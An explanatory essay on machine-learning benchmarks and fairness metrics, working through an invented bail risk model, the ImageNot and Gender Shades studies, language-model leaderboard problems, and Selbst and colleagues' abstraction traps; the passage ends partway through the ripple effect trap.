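# Benchmark Evaluation, Social Context and the Abstraction Traps in Machine-Learning Fairness

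## What benchmarks and fairness metrics measure

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. Developers usually judge the program with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They count the program's correct answers and compare the total with those of rival systems. Benchmarks exist for tasks such as reading handwriting, translating text and answering medical exam questions. Because courts, lenders and employers now act on predictions about individual people, researchers have added formulas called fairness metrics, which compare how a system treats different groups.

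Critics of benchmarks and fairness metrics argue that a score leaves out the people, institutions and politics that decide what a system does in use. The best-known version of this criticism is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which lists five "abstraction traps", or ways that leaving out the social setting defeats an attempt at fairness. Judging whether the critics are right requires some familiarity with the metrics themselves.

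### Training set, test set and leaderboard

Evaluation starts with a collection of past cases with known answers. For a model that predicts whether an arrested person will appear in court, one case might hold the person's age, charge and earlier record, together with whether the person appeared. The developer divides the collection into a training set, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust the model, and a test set, which the developer uses only to score the finished model. Without this division, a model that had merely memorised its examples would look perfect. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls the split the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. In his account, developers may do what they like with the training set, and models are ranked by their scores on the test set.

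In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent a task, and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The metric is the rule for turning many right and wrong answers into one number. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) add the leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. Their example is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model names each digit, and the metric is the share it names correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

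What does such a score entitle anyone to conclude? In the notation that Freiesleben and Zezulka use, the error that a developer observes on a test set of n cases is

observed error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the description of case i, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, yᵢ is the reference answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the observed error is the share of wrong answers. The developer wants to know the expected error, which is the average penalty over the whole population that the test cases came from. The observed error is a good estimate of the expected error if the test cases played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from one unchanging population, and are numerous enough.

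If those conditions hold, a benchmark supports a fairly strong conclusion about how well a model will do on more cases of the same kind, and about which of two models will do better on them. Any wider conclusion needs extra assumptions. For example, a test score can support the claim that one model predicts missed court dates better than another, but isn't enough by itself to show that the model will improve bail decisions.

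### Accuracy, precision, recall and false positive rate

In this invented example, a model scores each defendant's risk of missing court and flags as "high risk" those who score above a cutoff set by the court. The test set has 500 defendants from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 200 people miss court, and the model flags 200 people, 120 of them correctly. In group B, 100 people miss court, and the model flags 100 people, 60 of them correctly.

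| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed court (true positives, TP) | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Flagged, came to court (false positives, FP) | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged, missed court (false negatives, FN) | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged, came to court (true negatives, TN) | 220 | 360 | 580 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the model raised the flag, which in this case is bad news for the defendant. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that this usage is a frequent source of confusion, because in hiring a positive is the outcome that people want. Four metrics come straight out of the table:

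- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / everyone = 760 / 1,000 = 76%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 180 / 300 = 60%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 180 / 300 = 60%
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 120 / 700 = 17.1%

Precision is the share of flagged people who missed court. Recall is the share the model flagged among people who missed court, and the false positive rate is the share it flagged among the 700 who came.

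The model's accuracy of 76% is only six points higher than a court would get by flagging nobody, which would be right about the 700 people who appear, for an accuracy of 70%. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, describe the extreme case as the "accuracy paradox", in which a program scores 95% by always naming the class that 95% of cases belong to. Recall reveals this problem, because a program that flags nobody has a recall of zero. Yet accuracy was the most common metric among the 2,298 benchmark datasets that Blagec and colleagues examined. It appeared in 38% of them, and 83.1% of the datasets with accuracy had no other metric.

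Most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots, work in a similar way. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference answer. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These checks matter because an accuracy of 76% on 1,000 cases has a margin of sampling error of about 2.6 percentage points either side, so a model that scored 77% on another 1,000 defendants might be no better.

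A lower cutoff catches more of the people who will miss court but also wrongly flags more of those who won't. *Classification* gives the standard result that, if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to minimize mistakes by flagging anyone whose probability of missing court is above one half. If a false alarm is worse, the cutoff should be higher. Whoever sets the cutoff has therefore judged how bad it is to jail the wrong person relative to releasing the wrong person, whether or not anyone recorded that judgment.

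### Splitting the score by group

An average can hide a group for whom the system fails completely. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give a minimal case: a test set has 90 people from one group and 10 from another, and the system is right about all of the 90 and none of the 10. Its accuracy is 90%. The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting the score separately for each group. For the invented court, it looks like this:

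| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 84% |
| Share of people flagged | 40% | 20% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 10% |

Breaking scores down is simple, but researchers have been slow to do it. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers on computer vision and language processing from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Few of the papers broke scores down, and none included a fairness analysis. Researchers also have to decide how finely to break scores down. Barocas and colleagues point to the Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were higher for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so splitting the scores by gender alone or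 skin tone alone would have understated the problem.

A fairness metric measures whether some quantity in the table is the same for every group. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, which *Classification* sorts into three families by which quantity must be equal.

The equal flagging rates metric, also called demographic parity, requires a model to flag the same share of each group, whatever those people go on to do. The court model fails because it flags 40% of one group and 20% of the other. The metric is appealing because it needs no data on outcomes, which may be missing or distorted. But it is also easy to satisfy with poor decisions. *Classification* gives the hypothetical example of a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate.

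The equal error rates metric requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across groups. Here the false negative rates match, since the model misses 40% of the no-shows in each group. But the false positive rates differ, and people who would have come to court are more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, connect this metric with the point of view of the people the model scores, because it compares people who behaved alike.

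Equal precision requires flagged people to miss court at the same rate in each group. The model passes, because 60% of flagged people miss court in both groups. This matters to a judge, who sees the flag but doesn't know whether the person will miss court. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the property from a standard in psychological testing, under which people with the same score should be equally likely to have the outcome in every group. A stricter version would also compare unflagged people. The model would fail it, because 73.3% of unflagged people in group A appear in court, compared with 90% in group B.

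The same model passes one of the three tests and fails the other two. Retraining might not help, because the groups miss court at different rates, and Chouldechova showed that this difference alone can make the metrics conflict.

### What the 76% leaves out

Every figure so far treats the model as a box that takes in defendants' records and puts out flags. Computer scientists call this abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leaving out its surroundings. Abstraction lets the same learning method serve both a bank and a court, and Selbst and colleagues accept that it is essential to their discipline. But they argue that fairness is a property of the larger sociotechnical system, which is the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. In the invented court, that system would include the judge,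 the police who made the arrest and the law on bail.

Barocas and colleagues consider a face-recognition system that controls entry to a workplace. A developer can test it on stored photographs or by having employees and outsiders try to get through the door. Only the trial at the door includes the lighting there, the way people hold their heads and what the guard does when the system raises an alarm.

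For the court, the most obvious omission is the judge. A flag is advice, and a judge who follows it in some cases but not others changes the error rates defendants actually experience.

Accuracy gives equal weight to jailing a defendant needlessly and releasing one who then disappears. It also treats all needless detentions alike, although a week in jail affects a defendant with small children differently from one without. Mitchell and colleagues note that human decision-makers may consider a defendant's well-being or caring responsibilities, while models usually predict only one or two outcomes, such as a missed hearing or a new arrest.

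Someone also chose the outcome that the model predicts, such as missed hearings or new arrests. New arrests depend on the habits of the police as well as the conduct of the defendant. The range of possible responses is also a choice. If the court can only release, set bail or detain, no fairness metric will show that a text-message reminder or help with transport might have brought the same person to court. Mitchell and colleagues treat these decisions as fundamental to whether a model makes anything fairer, but much of the technical literature takes them as given.

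The invented example also includes outcomes for all 1,000 defendants, which real courts don't have. A person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing, so real data usually cover only the people whom earlier judges released. Mitchell and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels. A figure of 76% from real data would therefore describe how the model does on people whom a judge had thought safe to release, while the court wants to use it on everyone.

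### Four positions

Researchers who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with it.

One position is that benchmarks are sound for the limited purpose of ranking models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt supports this with evidence from image recognition, where rankings held up across datasets far better than scores did. However, Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks, calls the scientific case for them much less clear than the case against them, and warns that the stability of rankings does not carry over to the many-task benchmarks now used for language models.

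Selbst and colleagues argue that evaluation must include the social system, because fairness and justice are properties of systems such as courts and workplaces, not of the tools used in them.

Bean and colleagues, like Freiesleben and Zezulka, want measurements to have construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats benchmarks as instruments of power. It argues that current practice perpetuates four of the five "faces of oppression" that the philosopher Iris Marion Young described: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism.

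## The case for benchmarks

Before artificial intelligence had shared tests, its researchers made promises that nobody could check. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall a 1966 project in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of the field, gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Promises about translation and object recognition also came to little, and the government cut its funding. Benchmarks emerged because staff at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency and one of the field's main sponsors, then struggled to tell whether researchers had made progress on any of these problems.

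### A test that sponsors could trust

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, proposed stricter evaluation to overcome sponsors' reluctance to fund AI research. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reports that Wayne had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, assemble shared collections of recorded speech, and graded the programme by results on them. One early collection, TIMIT, appeared on CD-ROM in 1988. It held about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, and already had separate training and test portions.

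The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task framework. The sponsor picks a narrow problem, such as transcribing recordings. It publishes data for building a system, withholds other data for the test, and scores every team by the same rule. A team can't win by writing a persuasive report or choosing an easy demonstration. The linguist Kenneth Church called Wayne's project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and pointed out that sponsors could now plot progress over time. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. *Pre-read*, a set of course notes on benchmarks, describes the method as a response to a "credibility crisis" in language technology. It also quotes the statistician David Donoho, who considers the framework the idea from machine learning most neglected in statisticians' training.

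Accounts differ on how early benchmarks affected AI funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the best AI of the day could not beat "dumb" statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding drought. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan date the drought earlier and present the tests as a way out of it. The accounts could both be right if funders moved their money from older, rule-based AI to statistical methods. A defender of benchmarks would count that as a success, since the test had exposed an approach that didn't work.

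Other fields took up the method. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supported a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won easily and started the boom in deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. Biologists have held a similar contest since 1994 for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Freiesleben and Zezulka count the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis as the first for research driven by a benchmark. Developers test language models on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and company heads now quote their MMLU scores to shareholders.

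### Scores and rankings

Statisticians advise keeping a test set out of model building. Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and spent years adjusting models to raise their scores. In theory, benchmarking should have stopped working once it became popular. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt's explanation of why they worked anyway depends on distinguishing a model's score from its rank.

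A model's accuracy can drop sharply when the test set changes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on a new test set built in the same way as the original. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the order of the models barely changed. On one version of the new test set, none of the thirteen best models moved by more than one place. The drop was larger, 40% to 45%, on ObjectNet, whose less familiar pictures vary the viewpoint, background and rotation of objects. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by searching captions alone and also found much lower accuracy. They attribute this to ImageNet's makers having selected images by looking at them, which favours simple, stereotypical examples.

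These experiments all kept something of the original, such as its categories or the models already trained on it. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried to keep only its size. They chose 1,000 nouns outside ImageNet's categories and selected 1,000 pictures for each from a huge web crawl by comparing captions with the noun's dictionary definition, without anyone checking the labels. The pictures looked so different from ImageNet's that a program could tell which dataset one came from 97% of the time. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch. They already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet and might have unintentionally tuned them to reproduce that ranking. To guard against this, they gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance.

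| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pictures | Image searches, mainly Flickr | General web crawl |
| Labels | People checked them | Software matched them to captions |
| Accuracy of AlexNet, the weakest of the nine | 57% | about 40% |
| Accuracy of EfficientNet V2, the strongest | 85% | about 60% |
| Strongest divided by weakest | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and their relative improvements were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that the field would have recognised the same designs as advances if it had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot.

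A benchmark may not need clean labels. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems of work by Hardt's group, reports a proof that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label for each of many examples rather than several labels for each of fewer. This is useful for photographs, where labelling mistakes are mostly accidental, but less so for arrest records, because if police patrol one district more heavily than another, the errors all go in the same direction and a larger sample repeats them.

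### How far the rankings carry

Nine famous designs are a favourable sample because they span a decade of progress, and a large gap between two models is likely to persist when the dataset changes. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, randomly sampled 500 designs that needed similar amounts of computation and trained each on ImageNet and eight other datasets. Performance on ImageNet predicted performance well on museum photographs of beetles, and fairly well on skin lesions and coral. The relationship was strongly negative for spotting power lines, where designs that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly.

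The number of categories seems to explain part of this. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to two categories, the errors of the 500 designs became practically unrelated to their errors on the full version. The ImageNot result may not apply to bail decisions, because a model that predicts whether a defendant will miss court also has only two categories.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt adapted 19 models trained on ImageNet to six datasets collected for practical purposes. Among models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, ten more points there were associated with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six datasets, including those for melanoma and diabetic eye disease. A limit on the performance the data allowed does not explain the eye disease result, because the winners of a public competition scored 0.936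 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, while Fang and colleagues reached 0.896 with their own improved models. Extra data and better image preparation helped, but a newer model design did not.

Hardt's claim therefore holds best for models that differ a lot and for datasets collected in similar ways. Fang and colleagues note that earlier studies found steady gains on other web-image datasets. Even with these limits, rankings are much more stable than scores, and a researcher choosing which design to develop further mostly needs a ranking.

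### Where language models break the method

Hardt thinks the method no longer works as it stands. Quanta Magazine sums up his view of today's AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". The essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives three reasons.

One is unequal preparation. ImageNet competitors all trained on the same pictures, whereas language models train on enormous and often secret collections of web text, which may include material very like the test. A weaker model can then win, much as a weaker student can by cramming for the exam. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the damage with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings by Kendall's tau:

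tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means they agree on the order of only half the pairs of models. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically disagreed about roughly one pair of models in four. Even the two mathematics benchmarks reached only 0.55. Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. This raised the average to 0.76, so benchmarks disagreed about roughly one pair of models in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no training data from the benchmark.

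However, extra training changes what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues call the new quantity "model potential", or how well a model could do after adaptation. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model for its own work. Someone who will use a chatbot without adapting it still needs the direct test, where the disagreement remains.

Another problem arises when a leaderboard combines many tasks into one ranking, because combining rankings is a kind of election, and no voting rule is perfect. In an invented example, models A and B take three tests, and the leaderboard averages their ranks. A wins the first two tests and B wins the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join, finishing below both A and B on the first two tests but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that test, its average rank becomes 2, and B takes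 the lead with 1.67, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top of popular leaderboards in the same way, and that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

The last problem is that people are running out of ways to grade models that outperform them. Developers have turned to other models as judges, but these favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias using a small number of human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

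Tests also become obsolete faster than they used to. ImageNet guided research for nearly a decade. On its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, lists fourteen tests as "legacy", including a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds even when a benchmark is continually updated with questions that the newest models get wrong. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (October 2026) wrote that developers know far more about raising scores than about creating meaningful tests for the most advanced models.

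### What a ranking is worth to a court or a clinic

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let a program sort patients' scans, and learns that the program's design ranked first on two very different datasets. This is a good reason to prefer that design over the others. But the best design in the ImageNot experiment was wrong about 15% of the time on one dataset and 40% on the other, and the ranking, which was the stable part of the result, doesn't show which error rate the hospital should expect. It also doesn't show whether the hospital would do better with no program, because the experiment only compared nine designs with one another.

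Fairness metrics have the same weakness. A gap between two groups' false positive rates is a difference between two scores, and scores do not carry over from one dataset to another. The ImageNot experiment does not imply that a model with a small gap in one city will have a small gap in another.

Salaudeen and Hardt accept this limit. They treat benchmarks as tools for advancing science and warn against extending their result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do. The distinction is between evaluating a learning method and evaluating an application. Hutchinson and colleagues warn of the risks when application developers adopt researchers' evaluation habits.

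The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Raji and colleagues write that they "do not deny the utility" of benchmarks and object to presenting them as measures of general ability. Hardt lists the usual complaints, including gaming, bias, poorly paid labelling work and the advantage that benchmarks give to large companies, and concludes, "All of this is true." He defends benchmarks as a way of choosing between methods, and his argument does not support companies that quote a test score as proof that a product is ready for use.

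### Numbers as evidence of discrimination

Some people who distrust AI companies defend measurement because it lets outsiders demonstrate discrimination without seeing a company's code. The standard example is Gender Shades (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that about 80% of the people in one standard collection of face photographs, and 86% in another, were lighter-skinned, so a program could fail badly on darker faces and still score well. They made their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, then submitted it to commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender.

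In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*. They retested the three companies on the same photographs and added two more companies.

| Share of wrong guesses | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
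| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, are a rough comparison group. If face analysis had been improving everywhere, their error rates should have fallen too, but they were similar to the other companies' rates before the first audit. This suggests that publicity led the audited companies to improve. With only five companies, the evidence is suggestive at best, and because the follow-up reused the original photographs, a company may have improved more on faces like those in the test than on faces in general.

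Two of the three original products have no newer scores because the companies withdrew them. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its feature for predicting gender. Much of the testing now covers face-matching programs, which check whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST, the laboratory behind the early speech tests, examined 189 of these programs and found that false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, although some of the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps.

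Gender Shades also supports part of the critics' case. Existing benchmarks had missed the problem, and two researchers found it because they suspected it and built a test for it. Their test could show that a program guessed badly, but not whether anyone should sell a program that guesses gender from a face. It also required sending photographs to the programs, which anyone could do over the internet. A defendant, by contrast, usually can't run a thousand invented cases through a court's risk model.

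Even separate accuracy scores for each group can mislead. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a dataset from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers often use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, but 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. On accuracy alone, the model appears to favour both groups. But almost everyone whom the data record as Black or female earned less than the cutoff, so a model can be accurate for these groups even if it misses most of their high earners, which is an example of the accuracy paradox. An auditor would therefore have to check the model's recall for each group as well.

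## The five abstraction traps

A court that chooses the top-ranked model still has to use it with judges, lawyers and defendants. Selbst and colleagues argue that research on fair machine learning mostly leaves these people out. They see fairness as a property of whole institutions, so they regard calling a model fair as a category error, a word applied to the wrong kind of thing.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" criticises the general method of fairness research in machine learning from within the field. It describes most individual papers as "excellent on their own terms", and two of its five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write work that it uses as an example of the problem. Its remedies come from science and technology studies, the branch of social science that examines how people make, adopt and use technology.

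### Three frames

A frame is the boundary that an evaluator draws around the thing under test. The paper describes three, each wider than the one before.

| Frame | What the evaluator examines | Question about the court |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Whether the model's outputs match the recorded outcomes | Does the model predict missed hearings in new cases? |
| Data | The records and outcomes themselves, including each person's group | Do the errors, or the records behind them, differ between groups? |
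| Sociotechnical | The model together with the people and institutions that use it | Whom does the court jail, and is that fair? |

Fairness can't be defined within the algorithmic frame, because the only goal there is to capture the relation between records and outcomes. Fairness researchers therefore moved to the data frame, where they compare groups, look for bias in the records and sometimes alter the training data. Selbst and colleagues see value in this move, but object that it still treats bias as a mathematical problem and leaves out the wider setting. A risk model produces a score, but people judge the court by the result of the pretrial hearing, which may be release on the defendant's promise to return, release on bail, or detention. Only the sociotechnical frame includes those results.

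The paper criticizes fairness research, but its argument also applies to ordinary benchmarks. A benchmark compares a model's outputs with reference answers on unseen cases, which is almost exactly how the paper describes evaluation in the algorithmic frame. An accuracy score therefore belongs to a narrower frame than a fairness metric, which at least accounts for who the people are. So an accuracy score can't establish that a court is fair if even a fairness metric can't.

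*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) names benchmarks as part of the algorithmic frame. It puts fairness criteria there too, so the line between the two narrower frames isn't firm. Most evaluation stays within the algorithmic frame. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a review of 791 evaluation measures, which found that they concentrate on models and their outputs.

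*POTs* (2018), a paper on "protective optimization technologies", makes a related point in terms from software engineering. It separates the specification of a machine (S) from knowledge of its surroundings (K) and from the requirements that people want the whole system to meet (R). Proving that a machine satisfies a "fair" specification does not prove that the system meets the requirement of fairness, because the proof covers only S and the requirement depends on both S and K.

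The abstraction traps matter for a benchmark only when someone offers its score as evidence of what a system will do to people. If the score is used just to rank learning methods, leaving out the judge doesn't make it less valid, because the ranking isn't a claim about any court.

### The framing trap

An evaluator falls into the framing trap by promising fairness for a whole system after modelling only part of it. The paper's example is a risk tool guaranteed to keep racial disparity below some percentage if a court uses its recommended cutoffs for low, medium and high risk. The guarantee depends on judges following the tool's recommendations, but in most jurisdictions they don't have to, and they don't do so consistently. Some defer to the tool too readily, some ignore it, and some may depart from it more often for one group than for another. Following the tool only some of the time shifts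 the effective cutoff and weakens the guarantee, and biased departures may make it worthless.

The invented court with 1,000 defendants shows how large the effect can be. Suppose judges detain 90% of the flagged people in group A and 50% of those in group B, and nobody whom the model did not flag. Suppose also that they can't tell which flagged people would really have come to court. Then, for each group,

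wrongful detention rate = false positive rate × share of flagged people whom judges detain

| | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would have come to court | 300 | 400 | |
| Of these, wrongly flagged by the model | 80 (26.7%) | 40 (10%) | 2.7 |
| Share of flagged people whom judges detain | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| People wrongly detained | 72 (24%) | 20 (5%) | 4.8 |

The two ratios multiply, so a gap of 2.7 in the model becomes a gap of 4.8 in the jail. The test score does not change, because it does not depend on judges' decisions. Some measurements of the jail would not show the change either. In both groups, 60% of the people judges detain would have missed court, so an auditor who checked only for equal precision would find nothing wrong.

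A model can also fail a fairness metric that the system as a whole passes. If judges distrusted the tool's flags for group A and detained 30% of the people it flagged in that group, compared with 80% in group B, the wrongful detention rate would be 8% in both.

As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "heterogeneous engineering" from the sociologist John Law. It means designing machines together with the human arrangements around them. They compare a model to a mobile phone, which can't make a call without chargers, phone companies, regulators and standards bodies. In the court, the developer would record how often judges detain flagged people in each group and would state any guarantee in terms of detentions. The description of the system has to include the judges' decisions, though nobody has to engineer them.

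### The portability trap

The portability trap is moving a tool from the setting its makers had in mind to another one without asking whether the move will mislead or harm people. Computer scientists learn early to value code that other people can reuse, and machine learning encourages this by sorting problems according to the type of task. Predicting new offences, loan defaults and bad hires are all classification tasks, so the same software is used for all three.

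Fairness researchers have also designed general-purpose tools. The paper's main example is a 2018 method by Alekh Agarwal and others, which it describes as a "fair wrapper" because it fits around any classifier and makes the outputs satisfy a chosen metric. Such tools depend on assumptions about the world. A designer might assume that the records are close to the facts that matter, or that the groups are basically alike and any gap between them in the records is a distortion. The first assumption may well hold for a bank's records of missed payments, but it may not hold for arrest records, which also depend on where the police patrol. A tool built on the wrong assumption will either preserve a false difference between groups or erase a real one.

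Two courts in the same country can differ enough to cause problems when a model built for one is used in the other. Researchers can adjust a model to new data through domain adaptation and transfer learning, but Selbst and colleagues argue that these methods treat a new setting only as a change in the statistics. The methods could correct for a city where more defendants miss hearings, but not for one where the law gives judges different powers or where residents have different complaints about the courts.

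The portability trap is consistent with the ImageNot experiment, in which the ranking of image-recognition designs carried over to a new dataset. The experiment compared learning methods on two collections of photographs, while the portability trap concerns transferring a fairness guarantee from one institution to another.

The remedy draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French-designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich calls the pattern of use that designers build into an object its "script", and a script works only where the people and equipment it relies on are present. Selbst and colleagues ask developers to write down intended uses and known limits. Anyone who adopts an off-the-shelf algorithm should assume that it may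 need changes or may not work at all, even if it is labeled "fair".

This advice has a drawback, which the paper partly acknowledges. A designer who models one court's judges and adopts assumptions that suit that court ends up with a system that works only there, so every new court would need its own study. In the speech competitions of the 1980s, sponsors could compare research teams because every team faced the same test. Evaluation tailored to each site loses that basis for comparison.

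### The formalism trap

A fairness metric is a formula, and the formalism trap is to take the formula for the whole meaning of fairness.

When fairness formulas conflict, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants, the right one can't be chosen by mathematics alone and depends on the setting. When software screens job applications, wrongful rejections are the worse mistake, because they end an applicant's chance at the job, while wrongly passing an applicant only adds an interview for the employer. (The paper states this conclusion the wrong way round, apparently by a slip, but its reasoning is clear.) In criminal justice, the paper's main concern is false positives, which keep people locked up and deepen existing racial disparities in prisons.

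A more basic problem is that every available formula may be inadequate. Selbst and colleagues name three features of fairness that formulas leave out.

Fairness depends partly on procedure. In the United States, an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but can usually fire the same person for another reason. The outcome is the same, so a metric that compares outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. American regulators also have an "80% rule" for hiring, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's is a warning sign. An employer who hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.70, which is below the threshold. The employer can still argue that the selection test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicants can reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian's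 earlier work had used the 80% threshold alone as a measure of bias.

Fairness also depends on context. Employers, schools and courts constantly distinguish between people, and the philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that only the surrounding culture determines which distinctions are wrong. Finally, fairness is open to dispute. Elections, lawsuits and campaigns change what a society counts as discrimination, and a developer who fixes one definition in code takes a side without any public process.

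The paper draws on the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how new technologies settle into a standard form, rather than concluding that researchers should abandon formulas. At first, different groups want a technology to solve different problems, and several designs compete. "Closure" comes when the groups that matter regard the problem as solved. The best design doesn't always win, since powerful companies may push their own. People may also redefine the problem to fit a solution they already have. Fairness researchers risk this kind of closure if they agree that fairness is a mathematical property and then announce that they have achieved it. They may also become "accidental kingmakers" by serving the groups that already have access to them.

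The practical advice for courts is to use models that lawyers can interpret and to give the defence a formal chance to challenge a score because the data are wrong or because of the client's circumstances. Developers should also consult people who usually have no say, and record their own value judgments so that others can change them.

### The ripple effect trap

The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the people and values around it. The calculation about judges held their behaviour fixed at 90% and 50%, but real judges may behave differently after a year of working with the scores.

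Before a court adopts a risk tool, a probation officer makes a recommendation and the judge forms a view of the defendant. Once the tool is in use, the judge sees a risk score before deciding. Judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they dislike a private company's influence on their work. Suppose that judges in the invented court gradually came to detain 90% of flagged people in both groups. The ratio of wrongful detentions would improve from 4.8 back to 2.7, but nobody in group A would be better off, and the rate in group B would rise from 5% to 9%, putting another 16 people in jail needlessly.

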